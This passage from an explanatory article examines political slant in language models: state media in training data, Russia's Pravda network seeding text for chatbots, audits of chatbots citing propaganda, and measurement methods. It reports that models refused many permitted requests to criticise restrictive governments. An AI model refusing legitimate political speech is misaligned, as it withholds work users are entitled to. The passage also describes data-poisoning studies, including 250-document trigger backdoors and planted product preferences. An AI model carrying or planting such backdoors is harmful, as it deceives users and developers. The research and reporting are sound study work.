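AI judges found the same pattern in other models, and it was stronger in the larger ones. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

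The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real people. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, and the others came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 29 wanted an answer to a question. A slanted reply could therefore end up in documents that other people read.

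The rival explanation is hardest to rule out here. Patriotic bloggers and forum users could produce the same gap between languages without any script from the government, and their attitudes could explain the more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea. Developers may also post-train their models differently in different languages. The gap doesn't show which language's answers are more accurate, since English-language text has its own slant on China and some of the English answers may be too harsh.

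Comparing languages can also miss slant altogether, because a model that is equally favourable to China in both languages would show no difference. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. China regulates its own companies' models directly, which is a separate route of influence from media control. An American company could remove the difference between languages by internally translating every question into English, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would leave the underlying cause in place.

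A good score on a company's own neutrality test doesn't rule out this pattern either, because such a test can't detect the pattern unless it compares answers across languages. Fortune (2026) presented these findings alongside Anthropic's report that Claude scored 94% on the company's evaluation of political even-handedness.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Most Polish text, for instance, probably comes from Poland, whereas Spanish text comes from many countries with different media laws. They asked two OpenAI and two Anthropic models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both English and the national language. AI judges then picked the more favourable answer.

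The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its own language. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the OpenAI models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The relation held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

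Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in other ways. Many are poorer, and languages such as Turkmen and Tajik have much less text online than Swedish or Italian. A model that is weak in a language might give vague answers, which a judge could mistake for favourable ones. Waight and colleagues left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. They also asked about the United States in each language and generally did not find the same relation with press freedom, though it would probably have appeared there too if weak language skills were the main cause. But 37 countries are a small sample, and only ten of them fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom.

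The study also makes the rival explanation less plausible as a complete account. Patriotism might explain why people who write in Chinese praise China, but it wouldn't obviously explain why models favour a country more in its own language when its press is less free. Fear of punishment might explain this, since people who can be punished for criticism will publish less of it, but that fear is part of state control.

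The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available when the article came out. Waight and Yang write that the findings "hold steady". In Chinese, the newer models tended to be even more favourable to China than the older ones. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, lists ten newer models used for the memorisation test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers allowed these models longer replies and changed the instructions, because some had commented on the Chinese phrases in English instead of continuing them. This change in method could partly explain any differences in memorisation between the older and newer models.

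### Volume, repetition and censorship

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a large amount of text of a particular kind, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. Consistent wording makes the ideas easier for a model to learn. A smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggested that public health bodies can also influence models this way.

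An association of waste contractors that publishes in English would struggle to meet the third condition, because its articles compete with a vast amount of other text. If it published in Estonian, a few hundred articles with the same talking points might make up most of a model's training text on private rubbish collection.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) uses 118 million state media articles in 114 languages to estimate how much of the web text in each language comes from state outlets. In Uyghur, which is spoken mostly in China, the share reached 17.8%. Governments also publish for foreigners. Russia's English-language state media covers world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrates on Ukraine, so Russia's could affect models' answers in English on a wider range of subjects.

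State outlets also rarely charge readers, while independent newspapers depend on subscriptions and many now block AI crawlers. Waight and colleagues suggest that these differences make state media more likely to end up in training data.

A government can also increase its share of the text without publishing anything. Suppose the web contains 100 articles about a governor, of which 20 are official praise, 40 are neutral and 40 are critical. If censors delete the critical ones, official praise rises from 20% of the text to 33%, and a model trained on the remainder has no criticism to learn from. The remaining 60 articles are unchanged, and the neutral ones may be accurate.

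Counting state text can't detect this effect, so the 1.64% in the first study probably understates the state's influence on Chinese training data. Censorship also weakens the distinction between state media and ordinary Chinese opinion. In the third study, the researchers could remove copies of state text from the web pages, but they couldn't restore what censors had deleted or what people had been afraid to write. Some of the favourable shift from "ordinary" Chinese text may therefore also come from state control.

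The same problem affects Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, notes that most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the state. On LGBT rights, for example, wider restrictions in 2023 effectively made it a crime to disagree publicly with the official position. The developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic, which removes one-sided material but can't replace the arguments that people never published.

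### How a model hides the source

Someone who reads an editorial in a government newspaper can see who published it and discount it accordingly, but when a model learns the same argument in training and repeats it in different words, the reader can't see the source. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because it turns a government's strategic message into seemingly objective information. Hendrix (2026) adopted the term in the headline *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

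State media claims are harder to trace when a model absorbs them in training than when a chatbot retrieves them. A chatbot that looks up a state news article can link to it, so the user can check where the claim came from. After training, there may be no article to cite, since the answer can draw on thousands of documents, most of them from sites with no visible tie to the government. However, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports in a memo that chatbots using retrieval often send users to state media because it is free, while much of the Western press is behind paywalls.

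The six studies give good reason to think that state-controlled text can slant a foreign model, and fairly good reason to think it has slanted commercial ones. The laundering argument also assumes that readers believe the models' answers and would trust the same words less under a government's name, but the studies don't test either assumption.

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, but that may change. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos de inteligencia* (Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing has launched an ambitious plan to produce and export high-quality training data. Researchers suspect the pro-Russian Pravda network of seeding training data, a less open method.

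## Can slant be planted in models on purpose?

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network publishes a huge amount but has hardly any readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish about 3.6 million articles a year. One of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the operators were probably trying to reach AI models instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

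The evidence of intent is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But French investigators traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, not to Dougan. Its operators may also have a financial motive for publishing so much. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

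### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, picked 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social media platform, Truth Social. NewsGuard's analysts wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a question worded as if the claim were true ("leading"), and a request meant to elicit misinformation ("malign"). Ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of their answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

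Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They asked each chatbot 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each worded three ways | 13 neutral questions |
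| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates in both tests. They repeated false claims at very different rates, but much of that difference probably comes from the wording and the scoring.

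A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's test were malign, whereas Alyukov and colleagues used no malign or leading prompts. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. But loaded wording can't explain all the failures. NewsGuard also asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots repeated that claim too.

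Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of scoring answers that repeated a claim the same as answers that flagged it as disinformation. This seems only partly fair, because under NewsGuard's definitions an answer that classified the claim as misinformation was a debunk, while one that repeated it and only urged caution was a failure. There is a case for this strictness, since a reader may never reach the caveat.

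The delay between the tests may also matter. NewsGuard's report and the press coverage of it gave chatbots new pages debunking some of the same claims, and companies sometimes fix the specific answers that an audit criticises.

The citations were also spread very unevenly across chatbots and questions, which the 5% and 8% averages don't show. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network. On three questions, including whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, it cited the network in all eight sessions. The test used only 13 questions, so replacing a few of them could change the overall rate considerably.

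Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited the network. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support disinformation. Similarly, in NewsGuard's test, at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim didn't link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots tested don't cite sources, so some of those answers may have drawn on the network without showing it. But the network mostly copies claims that Russian state media and influencers have already spread, so chatbots could have picked them up from those sources instead. The 33% figure therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that appeared on Pravda sites, not the network's own effect.

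A newer test was more reassuring. In July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to put 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots, in neutral and leading versions. According to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods on average. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the engines' links. The chatbots may have improved since 2025, but the new test also left out the malign prompts.

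Google objected that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. The objection applies to all three tests, because the researchers started from known falsehoods. The percentages measure how chatbots handle such questions, not how often an ordinary user will run into Russian propaganda.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells its reliability ratings, and subscribers can see its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, so every report that chatbots use bad sources promotes its product. Alyukov and colleagues also fault the company for not publishing all its prompts. But NewsGuard helped to produce NPR's more favourable result, which counts against the suspicion that it looks only for alarming results.

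### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate search results. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but the same problem affects chatbots that search the web.

The pattern of citations fits this explanation. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets have debunked many times, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers cited the network. They also asked five questions that closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and 20 of those 160 answers cited the network. They argue that if seeding had worked broadly, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. NPR cites a supporting working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher,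 which found that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

But data voids and seeding are compatible explanations. Someone who invents a story about 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia creates a void, because no reporter has written about laboratories that don't exist. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that both play a part. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network doesn't seem to target voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their point about intent is reasonable, but a network that publishes in bulk will still fill many voids without aiming at them.

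Domestic campaigns can use voids too. National newspapers may have nothing on what one candidate for the US House of Representatives thinks about the cost of living. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presents itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

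The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive race. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that mostly support Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement. ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). The test was small, but NPR also found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so ChatGPT's behaviour was not inevitable.

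ChatGPT may have been right that McCann's plan was the most detailed one it could find, because somebody had published 16 articles about him. A waste contractor could gain the same advantage by setting up a "local news" site before the council's vote on rubbish collection, since few other pages would discuss the contract.

An example from the right is the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests by *The Washington Post* of how often chatbots cited the site. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. These rates show that one person's site can become a major source for chatbots, but not whether it made their answers more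 conservative.

### Has planted text reached the models themselves?

All these cases involve retrieval, which can pick up new text within days. A fake video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct appeared on 20 October 2026. By 2 November, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's false claims. Training a new model takes much longer, so the tools almost certainly found the claims on the web.

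NewsGuard blurs the distinction between retrieved and learned claims. It writes that the network has "infected" AI tools and explains how propaganda could saturate their training data, but its direct evidence is links that chatbots found while answering. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, just two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. Blocking the site would stop such citations but wouldn't undo anything a model had learned in training. Because the chatbots had web access, neither audit shows which claims were retrieved and which were learned.

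The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for planted text in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, counted 37 English-language Pravda articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if a single release held all 40,000 articles, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the pages on a subject that few other sites cover could be much larger.

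Planted slant may also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources.

A page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, because developers remove duplicates and filter out pages they consider low quality. DFRLab therefore tested what Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had memorised. It gave the version without post-training the opening sentence of an article to continue, much as Waight and colleagues had done with Chinese phrases. The model reproduced an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article, from January 2023, made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

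This result shows that Russian state propaganda got into the model's training data, but it is weak evidence on whether slant can be planted on purpose. RT has millions of visitors a month and publishes for human readers, so the case resembles the unplanned influence of Chinese state media. DFRLab couldn't run the same test on the Pravda network because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

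DFRLab also tested the model with text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites during 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of that text. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising their wording, which this test can't detect. Either way, a large number of pages in a crawl is poor evidence of what a model has learned.

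The RT article has the opposite limitation, because DFRLab didn't test whether it had changed the model's answers about Ukraine. DFRLab's statement that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' responses therefore goes further than its evidence.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab supports its warning with an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, writing that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model's answers. The experiment showed this for only one behaviour, which is unrelated to opinions.

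Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 documents planted in their training text to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and in the successful cases the increase exceeded 200.

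The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

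Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. But further training on clean text slowly weakened that behaviour, so a planted response may fade if later text doesn't reinforce it. Their largest model was also about one-thirtieth the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, a model can learn what should follow it only from the planted documents, however large the collection is. But a model's view on private rubbish collection also depends on everything else people have written about the subject. If 250 planted documents praise contractors and a small collection has 5,000 other documents on the topic, the planted ones are 4.8% of the documents on the topic. In a collection 20 times larger, with 100,000 other documents on the topic, they are only 0.25%. The finding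 that a fixed number of planted documents is enough therefore probably doesn't carry over to a widely discussed political question. It might be more relevant to an obscure one, because little else has been written about it.

An earlier experiment came closer to planting an opinion. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to make models favor one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or favor a false comparison over the true one, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The attack needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. They counted it as a success if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. The effect survived post-training.

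Zhang and colleagues used far more text for this than Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents came to only about 420,000 tokens. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which planted documents made up 0.1%, or about 100 million. In a collection of a trillion tokens, the same share would be a billion. If the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would supply 40 million tokens, or 4% of that billion. However, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1% for this test, and a smaller share might also have worked.

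It isn't clear that obscure subjects are easier to target in training, as they seem to be in retrieval. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained existing models further on text that contained false statements. The models' answers often flipped abruptly instead of changing gradually, and when all the extra text was false, about 100,000 tokens were enough to produce a visible shift. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, which is the opposite of what the data-void explanation would suggest.

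None of these three experiments planted a political view. The researchers who shifted Llama's political answers with scripted Chinese news chose all of the extra text themselves. An outside publisher can't control what else a model is trained on or whether the developer keeps the planted pages.

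## How slanted are current models, and what do developers add?

Most current models lean left in American tests, but how far they lean depends heavily on the test method. A developer, unlike an outside publisher, decides which pages to keep in the training data, how to post-train the model and what standing instructions to give it. Some developers have clearly changed their models' politics, on purpose or by accident.

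### Four ways to measure slant

A forced-choice questionnaire, such as the 62-statement Political Compass Test, makes a model agree or disagree with a fixed list of statements. It is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends on the role the model is playing. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven open models while the models played 200,000 invented people. Even without an added political label, the largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the ideological space. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in that direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

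A questionnaire also can't measure the slant of a model that refuses to answer, though that model may still write a one-sided essay. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to respond.

Researchers can instead ask models for ordinary writing and have people or other models rate it. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the ratings also depend on the rater's slant. An AI judge that learned from the same left-leaning text as the models it rates may rate a mildly left-leaning answer as neutral.

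*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used parliamentary votes as an outside standard for measuring slant. It asked models to vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing populist and far-right ones. Most of the models were small and old, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5.

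Votes reflect more than ideology, however. Opposition parties support many motions that the government rejects, so a model that tends to answer "for" will resemble the opposition. The Dutch parties that the models agreed with most, including the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, were in opposition throughout the period. But a tendency to answer "for" can't fully explain the results, because the far-right Forum for Democracy was also in opposition and was among the parties the models agreed with least.

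Paired prompts differ in only one detail. Chen and colleagues also attributed each motion to every party in turn. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when the prompt names no party, and 50 of the same motions when the prompt attributes them to one party, its bias index for that party is −10%. Right-wing parties had the clearest negative scores. The content of the motions can't explain the shift, because their text stayed the same.

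Other pairs of prompts ask for opposite arguments, such as one essay for a private rubbish contract and one against it. Claude scored 94% for even-handedness on a test of this kind, in a comparison of six models that Harvey (2025) describes in *Anthropic*. A good score shows that a model helps both sides equally when they ask, but the test doesn't cover what the model writes for a councillor who asks about the contract without requesting an argument for either side.

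### Why the 2026 audits disagree

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested six models on controversial political matters (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

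In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a LinkedIn post, and worded each request neutrally, in favour and against. They collected 148,302 Swedish texts from six models. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the work, announced it under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), with Grok as the exception.

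Five companies had models in both tests. The last column counts the proposals for which at least half of the texts a model wrote in response to a neutral request were neutral or balanced.

| Company | Only left-leaning arguments (*Washington Post*) | Mostly neutral text (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% of answers | 77 of 107 proposals |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 |
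| xAI | 40% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 43 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. This may be partly because the tests used different OpenAI models. But both tests used Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's answers were one-sidedly left in the American test and showed no clear party preference in the Swedish one, so the method or the country must also matter.

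The Swedish method tends to place models in the middle. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against). They then measured the average distance between each model's scores and the positions of the eight parties in parliament, which Swedish voting guides always record as ±1 or ±2. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, although the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

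A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's positions, which must lie between 1 and 2. All the measured distances lie between 1.45 and 1.92. A party with milder positions would look closer to such a model whatever its politics, so the Social Democrats' small lead is weak evidence of a slant toward them.

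The models also tended to support whatever was proposed. When the request was neutral, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive demand, and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. A model that argues for both sides' proposals gets a centrist average score, even if every text it writes is one-sided.

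The result for Grok holds despite this objection. It took the conservative side on both proposals, opposing the third legal gender (−0.46) and supporting repeal of the act (+1.92). It was also much more favourable than the other models to making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against an average of −0.03). Yet when told which side to argue, Grok complied about as reliably as the rest, in 93% of texts in favour and 97% of texts against, so a test that only asked for opposite arguments would have missed most of the difference between Grok and the other models.

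All these scores come from one AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for people to check, but the checking was not finished when they published.

Country makes a difference because the political centre varies between countries. An essay in favour of tax-funded healthcare sounds left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. That comparison holds the method roughly constant, so it is better evidence for the effect of country than the contrast with *The Washington Post*. Still, no one has put the same questions to the same models in both countries and scored the answers in the same way, so how much each cause contributes remains a guess.

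Personalisation appears to explain little of the slant. Both tests left out the user's history, which ChatGPT can remember and use. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the midterm elections. Software sent the same questions through each user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the answers from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans.

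ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the difference between two answers given with memory off as a baseline. Turning memory on increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. By that estimate, memory puts a Democrat's and a Republican's answers only about 0.2 points apart. The slant came from what ChatGPT emphasized, and it rarely told anyone how to vote.

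These figures are preliminary, and the small average shift could hide larger ones among people who talk politics with ChatGPT every day. Personalisation can also come from a user's name and approximate location, which the chatbot may see even with memory off. But an effect of this size can't explain the gap between ChatGPT's 80% and Gemini's 7%.

### Refusing to criticise restrictive governments

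A model can also show slant through what it refuses to write. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, tested ten models from six companies with requests in English for protest flyers, satirical poems and other criticism of governments and leaders. Meta funds the Board to review its content decisions. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that punish it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

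ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. The requests came from an Australian internet address, and the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* adds that the models ran mainly on American servers, so the laws of those leaders' countries didn't obviously require the models to refuse.

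When the Oversight Board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to answer that users should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to answer that users should not protest against the restrictive ones, but that might be a warning about the danger, so these answers don't show that the models preferred the restrictive governments. A scale from "for" to "against" can't capture both support for a government and a warning about protesting against it.

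Waight and colleagues traced favourable answers about China to Chinese-language text, but the Board's requests were in English, so that explanation may not apply. The Board couldn't determine the cause, but suggested both bias in the training data and companies' concern about legal risk. In its summary, the Board lists every company tested except xAI as having models significantly less likely to criticise restrictive governments. xAI presumably trains on much of the same web text as its rivals, so the difference may partly reflect company policy.

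### How post-training moves a model

Developers can shape a model's slant most directly through example answers. The model learns to reproduce these answers, including what they mention first and what they leave out. Chen, He and colleagues found that the slant can spread to other subjects.

Training on preference judgments can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly uniform habit in the model. Developers commonly assume that each reply has a score *r* and that raters choose reply A over reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If 60% of raters prefer an answer about rubbish collection that opens with jobs to one that opens with savings, the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

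Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. In the ideal solution, the odds of A over B are multiplied by e^(0.41/β). If the model originally gave the two openings equally often, the jobs opening would appear in 60% of answers with β = 1 and about 98% with β = 0.1, a common setting. Real training stops short of this solution and also rewards many other qualities, but the calculation shows how a 60–40 split among raters can almost disappear from the answers.

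Developers may add slant even if they reward only accuracy and their raters have no political aim. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained scoring models to rate true factual statements above false ones. The models also gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

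Companies also write rules that people or other models use to judge replies. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to describe political views in terms their holders would accept.

### Grok, Gemini and the Chinese models

Grok provides the clearest evidence of how a system prompt can affect a model's replies. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July the company added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

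*The New York Times* (2025) asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the changes to the instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, so even deliberate steering was imprecise. Elon Musk has said that he wants Grok closer to his own views, and Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that more of Musk's values now appear in Grok's texts. Brookings also found that Grok was the only chatbot that had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. Yet in *The Washington Post*'s test, Grok 4.3 still gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers.

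In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Critics on the right took this as proof of a progressive agenda. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Training data probably didn't cause the error, because historical photographs would have pushed the model toward showing white soldiers.

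In China, the state sets the direction of the slant that developers add. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep a list of at least 500 questions for their models to refuse, and the models should refuse at least 95% of them. The rules cover only services offered inside China, but if a company builds the refusals into a model's weights, everyone who downloads the model gets them too.

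Other developers can weaken this influence. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity post-trained DeepSeek-R1 further on about 40,000 prompts about subjects that China censors, and released a version that answers questions about them. Post-training can therefore undo the refusals, but it may not be the only source of the slant, because Chinese text is slanted too. The state's influence is also limited to certain subjects. On *The Washington Post*'s questions, DeepSeek's newer model leaned left, much as OpenAI's did.

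In July 2026, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, 2026). In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert considers it speculative that companies do this, but regards the refusals documented by the Oversight Board as a real problem.

### What outsiders can trace

When a chatbot changes within days, as Grok did, the developer is the likely cause, because no one can pre-train a large model that quickly. The developer is also the likely cause of an error that runs against the training data and that the company admits. Large differences between companies' models also suggest that developers are responsible. Google and OpenAI surely train on much of the same public web, yet one company's model presented both sides almost every time and the other's seldom did. However, the companies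 may filter that web differently, and filtering is a decision about data.

The evidence that slant comes from training data is strongest for open models. OLMo 3 already leaned left before post-training, and scripted Chinese news shifted Llama under controlled conditions. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, outsiders don't know who rated the answers or what instructions the raters had. A company could settle much of the question of where its model's slant comes from by testing the model before and after each stage of post-training and publishing the results.

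The Oversight Board found that models often explained their refusals confidently, but such explanations are generated text and don't record what happened in training. Asking a model therefore doesn't help establish what its developers added. Tests through a programming interface are also limited because they bypass the consumer product's instructions and search tools, and CITP points out that commercial chatbots can behave quite differently from the models underneath.

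### Slant that passes from model to model

A model can also pick up slant from another developer's model. Companies often use a strong model, the "teacher", to write training examples for a new one, the "student". If the teacher usually lists savings before jobs when it describes private rubbish collection, the student will learn to do the same. This may be one reason a company with conservative aims can end up with a left-leaning product, though Gab hasn't published enough about Arya for anyone to check whether that happened there.

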